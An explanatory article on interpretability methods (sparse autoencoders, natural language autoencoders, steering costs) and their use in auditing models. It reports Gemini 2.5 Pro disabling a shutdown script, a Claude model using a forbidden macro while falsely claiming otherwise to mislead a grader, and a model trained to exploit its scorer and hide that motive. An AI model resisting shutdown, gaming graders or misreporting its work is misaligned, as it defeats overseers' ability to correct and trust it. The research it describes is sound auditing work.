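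In the Opus 4.6 investigation, researchers used SAE features to explain a behaviour, not to control it. In one test, the model had to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Researchers used gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to this answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran, and they influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's result did. This suggests that the model had calculated the answer in advance and relied on its own result.

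### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025 it reported poor results on practical tasks and gave the research lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published late that year, the team says it thinks it went wrong by judging SAEs mostly on how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but the team did not know what a somewhat smaller error would make possible.

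The team learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks. It had expected classifiers that relied on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model). The team still considers them useful for discovering things nobody has thought to look for, such as a hidden goal or signs that a model recognises an entity. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for that purpose.

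OpenAI's better experience is consistent with this advice. Its researchers did not know which concepts linked bad car advice with bank robbery, so they used a dictionary learned without labels to get a list of candidates. Anthropic's auditors already knew they wanted to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, and they could write a pair of prompts that differed in it. Product developers usually know which behaviour they want to change, so they are more often in the auditors' position. This is a reason to use features to discover unexpected causes and simpler methods to control known behaviours.

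The team now recommends trying simple methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. Researchers tested this explanation by making clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the problems, and the model then always complied.

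Neel Nanda, who leads the team, made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team does not claim that more ambitious work is useless or that SAEs could never improve, and its members disagree about how much research should be driven by curiosity. Its negative results show that better reconstruction is a poor substitute for testing a dictionary on its intended use. These results mainly concern classification and unlearning, so they don't directly show how well features can be isolated or combined.

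### Reading activations in plain language

SAE features still need someone to work out what they mean. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that produces explanations in ordinary words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original. The measure of success is

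fraction explained = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached between 0.6 and 0.8. To keep the texts readable, the team first trained the models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

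NLAs helped researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used a macro, a programming shortcut that its instructions prohibited, and added a variable stating that it had not. In the audit of that model, an NLA explanation described this as an attempt to mislead a grader.

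An NLA can also produce an intervention. The operator edits the explanation, reconstructs an activation from each version of the text, and takes the difference Δ. The edited activation is

x′ = x + α‖x‖Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the size of the change relative to the original activation. In one test, Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced rabbits with mice in the explanation, along with related words, and steered with the difference. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the altered lines were awkward. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation of how the model expected a grader to treat even numbers. The model then gave more odd numbers, and the edit worked better than a random vector.

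This form of interpretable control is appealing because the operator writes the intended change in words. But the resulting vector may contain more than those words suggest, so a text edit may also have unintended effects. The explanations also contain false claims. For example, one explanation of an activation from a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text did not mention. Explanations were more reliable about broad themes than about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were also more reliable.

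The team compared NLAs and SAEs by having AI agents use them to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. NLAs helped agents discover this motive even without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help; agents using them found features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive that connected them. In earlier work, an SAE had helped with a similar task when its training data included the documents used to create the hidden motive. An SAE may therefore miss a rare concept unless its own training data covers it.

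NLAs do not fully replace SAEs, partly because they are slow. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so running them on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs can process much more text. Anthropic continued to develop SAEs after introducing NLAs. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes work on a version of SAEs that averages over turns of a conversation.

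### Use in normal service and its costs

No developer is publicly known to use feature interventions to control a widely used model in normal service. Golden Gate Claude was available to the public, but only for a day and as a research demonstration. A company could be using such edits without announcing it, but there is no public record of how well they work over months of ordinary use.

Feature interventions require most of their computation before the model is used. A dictionary is specific to a model and a layer, and training it requires a large collection of activations. For one layer of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used 136 billion tokens of text. Templeton and colleagues note that training compute also grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so an SAE takes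 less compute to train and run. A dictionary can still work after a short period of fine-tuning, but longer training may change the model enough to require a new dictionary.

Storage shows how quickly the costs grow with the number of layers. An SAE with 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B needs an encoder vector and a decoder direction of 4,096 numbers for each feature. That makes

2 × 4,096 × 131,072 ≈ 1.07 billion numbers

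for one layer, or about 13% as many as the model's own 8 billion parameters. Dictionaries of this size for all 32 layers would contain about 34 billion numbers, more than four times as many as the model.

Someone also has to describe the features. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a team that includes researchers from Alibaba, say in *Safe-SAIL* that explaining every feature is prohibitively expensive. They trained SAEs on Qwen2.5 3B and described 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. To check a description, they had a language model use it to predict whether the feature was active in each segment of a text, instead of predicting its value at every token. This reduced the cost of the checks by 55%.

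The SAE's settings also had a large effect on how many safety-related features Weng and colleagues found. In one comparison at the same layer, they found 1,160 with an SAE that had 200 active features per token and 366 with one that had 20. A developer may therefore have to train several SAEs before finding a useful one. This work also produced a public diagnostic tool that shows which features are active in a text.

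Running an edit can take very little compute by comparison. Once the developer has chosen a feature and a strength, adding its direction takes only 4,096 additions per token in Llama 3.1 8B, and the rest of the dictionary is unnecessary. Removing a feature takes more compute because its value changes from token to token. An ordinary ReLU SAE lets the software calculate that one value separately, but with a Top-k SAE it has to compare all the features to find out which are active. For the dictionary above, this takes about 540 million multiplications per token, or roughly 7% of the work the model does. Neurons don't require training a dictionary, which is one reason for the renewed interest in them at Goodfire and elsewhere.

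Finally, the operator needs access to the model's activations. Anyone can edit an open model on their own computer, but customers who use a closed model through an ordinary text interface can change only the prompt. These customers depend on the developer to offer feature controls, and outside researchers need the developer's permission to test them.
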